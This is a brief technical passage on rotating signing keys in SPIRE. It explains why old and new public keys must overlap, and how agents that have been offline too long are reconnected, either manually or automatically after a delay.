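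Replacing a signing key requires an overlap, as with the mail key. Every program needs the new public key before it can verify certificates signed with the new private key, and it must keep accepting the old one until the old certificates expire. SPIRE's helpers normally receive new public keys automatically. But if a machine is offline for too long, its list of keys becomes outdated and its helper can no longer verify the server. By default, an administrator must then reconnect it manually. SPIRE can be set to do this automatically after a ten-minute delay if the helper has a trustworthy source for the current keys.
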